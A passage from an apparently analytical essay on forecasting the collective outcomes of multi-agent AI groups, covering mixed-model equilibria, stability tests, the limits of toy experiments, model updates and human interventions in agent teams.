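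Cross-play is necessary because agents from different companies may respond differently, and testing each product with copies of itself can miss outcomes that appear only in a mixture. Suppose two products both have β = 2, but one has a bias of 0.3 towards the first opinion and the other has an equal bias towards the second. A group of either product alone has a single outcome, because 0.3 is above the threshold of 0.27. In a group with equal numbers of both, the average response is

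$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(2(m+0.3)) + \tanh(2(m-0.3))\big],$$

which has two stable solutions, at about 4 and 96 percent support. The mixed group depends on its start even though neither product does so on its own.

An evaluator can test whether an outcome is stable by temporarily adding stubborn agents or altering some notes, then removing the disturbance and checking whether the group returns to that outcome. The test has to run long enough to distinguish a slow return from a new outcome. It should also include disturbances of different sizes, because a group that recovers from 5 stubborn agents may not recover from 15.

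A forecast should give a distribution of outcomes. If groups in the worked example are equally likely to start anywhere between 20 and 60 percent support, half of them end near 3 percent and half near 99 percent, so no group ends near the average of 51 percent. If the agents never settle, the forecast should instead give the range of their behaviour and how far ahead the forecast is reliable. That may be only a few updates if the behaviour is chaotic.

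### Reasons such a forecast could fail

The clearest evidence for several possible outcomes comes from toy settings, where agents choose letters or opinions, see a simple summary of the others' choices and have no other task. An agent doing real work also has files, instructions and a user, any of which could influence it more than the other agents do. If that influence is strong enough, it acts like a large bias h and leaves only one outcome. The more realistic studies show that groups behave differently from single agents, but they do not establish that the same group doing the same work can settle into either of two lasting outcomes. The second step of the argument is therefore much better supported for conventions and opinions than for practical tasks.

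Most of these experiments use identical copies of a model, which makes forecasting easier because one response curve describes every agent. Similarity may also help agents coordinate, as in the card and cooking games, but it caused the crowding at the servers. Results for copies may not hold for groups of different models. Even different models are not fully independent, since De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs leaned in similar directions across the opinions they tested.

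Replacing the agents in a group does not necessarily erase its history, since conventions on the wiki could pass between agents that were never active at the same time. Replacing the model, however, can change the response curve. If a group in the worked example is at 3 percent support and an update raises its bias from 0.1 to 0.3, support rises to 99 percent and stays there even if the operator later restores the old model. Operators therefore have to repeat any forecast after an update.

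A new model may respond differently to the same incentives. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which agents meet new partners and can pay a cost c to give them a larger benefit b. If agents can gossip publicly about how others behaved, and the discount factor is at least c/b, general cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria. Without gossip, universal defection is the only equilibrium, yet GPT-4o mini still helped 36 percent of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 in its chat mode never did. Equilibrium theory alone could not have predicted either rate. Models built for reasoning generally followed the incentives more closely than chat models.

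People can also intervene, which experiments with isolated agents don't capture. In the clinic task, adding three instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. In the group-order task, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages recovered 73.1 percent of the failed Opus 5 episodes, compared with 45.5 percent for simply rerunning them.

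But intervention has to come in time. The wiki's moderator eventually deleted almost all the agents' pages, typically about 15 days after they were created. Only 292 of the 4,024 pages were gone when the agents stopped, so most of the notes were available to copy the whole time the agents were active.
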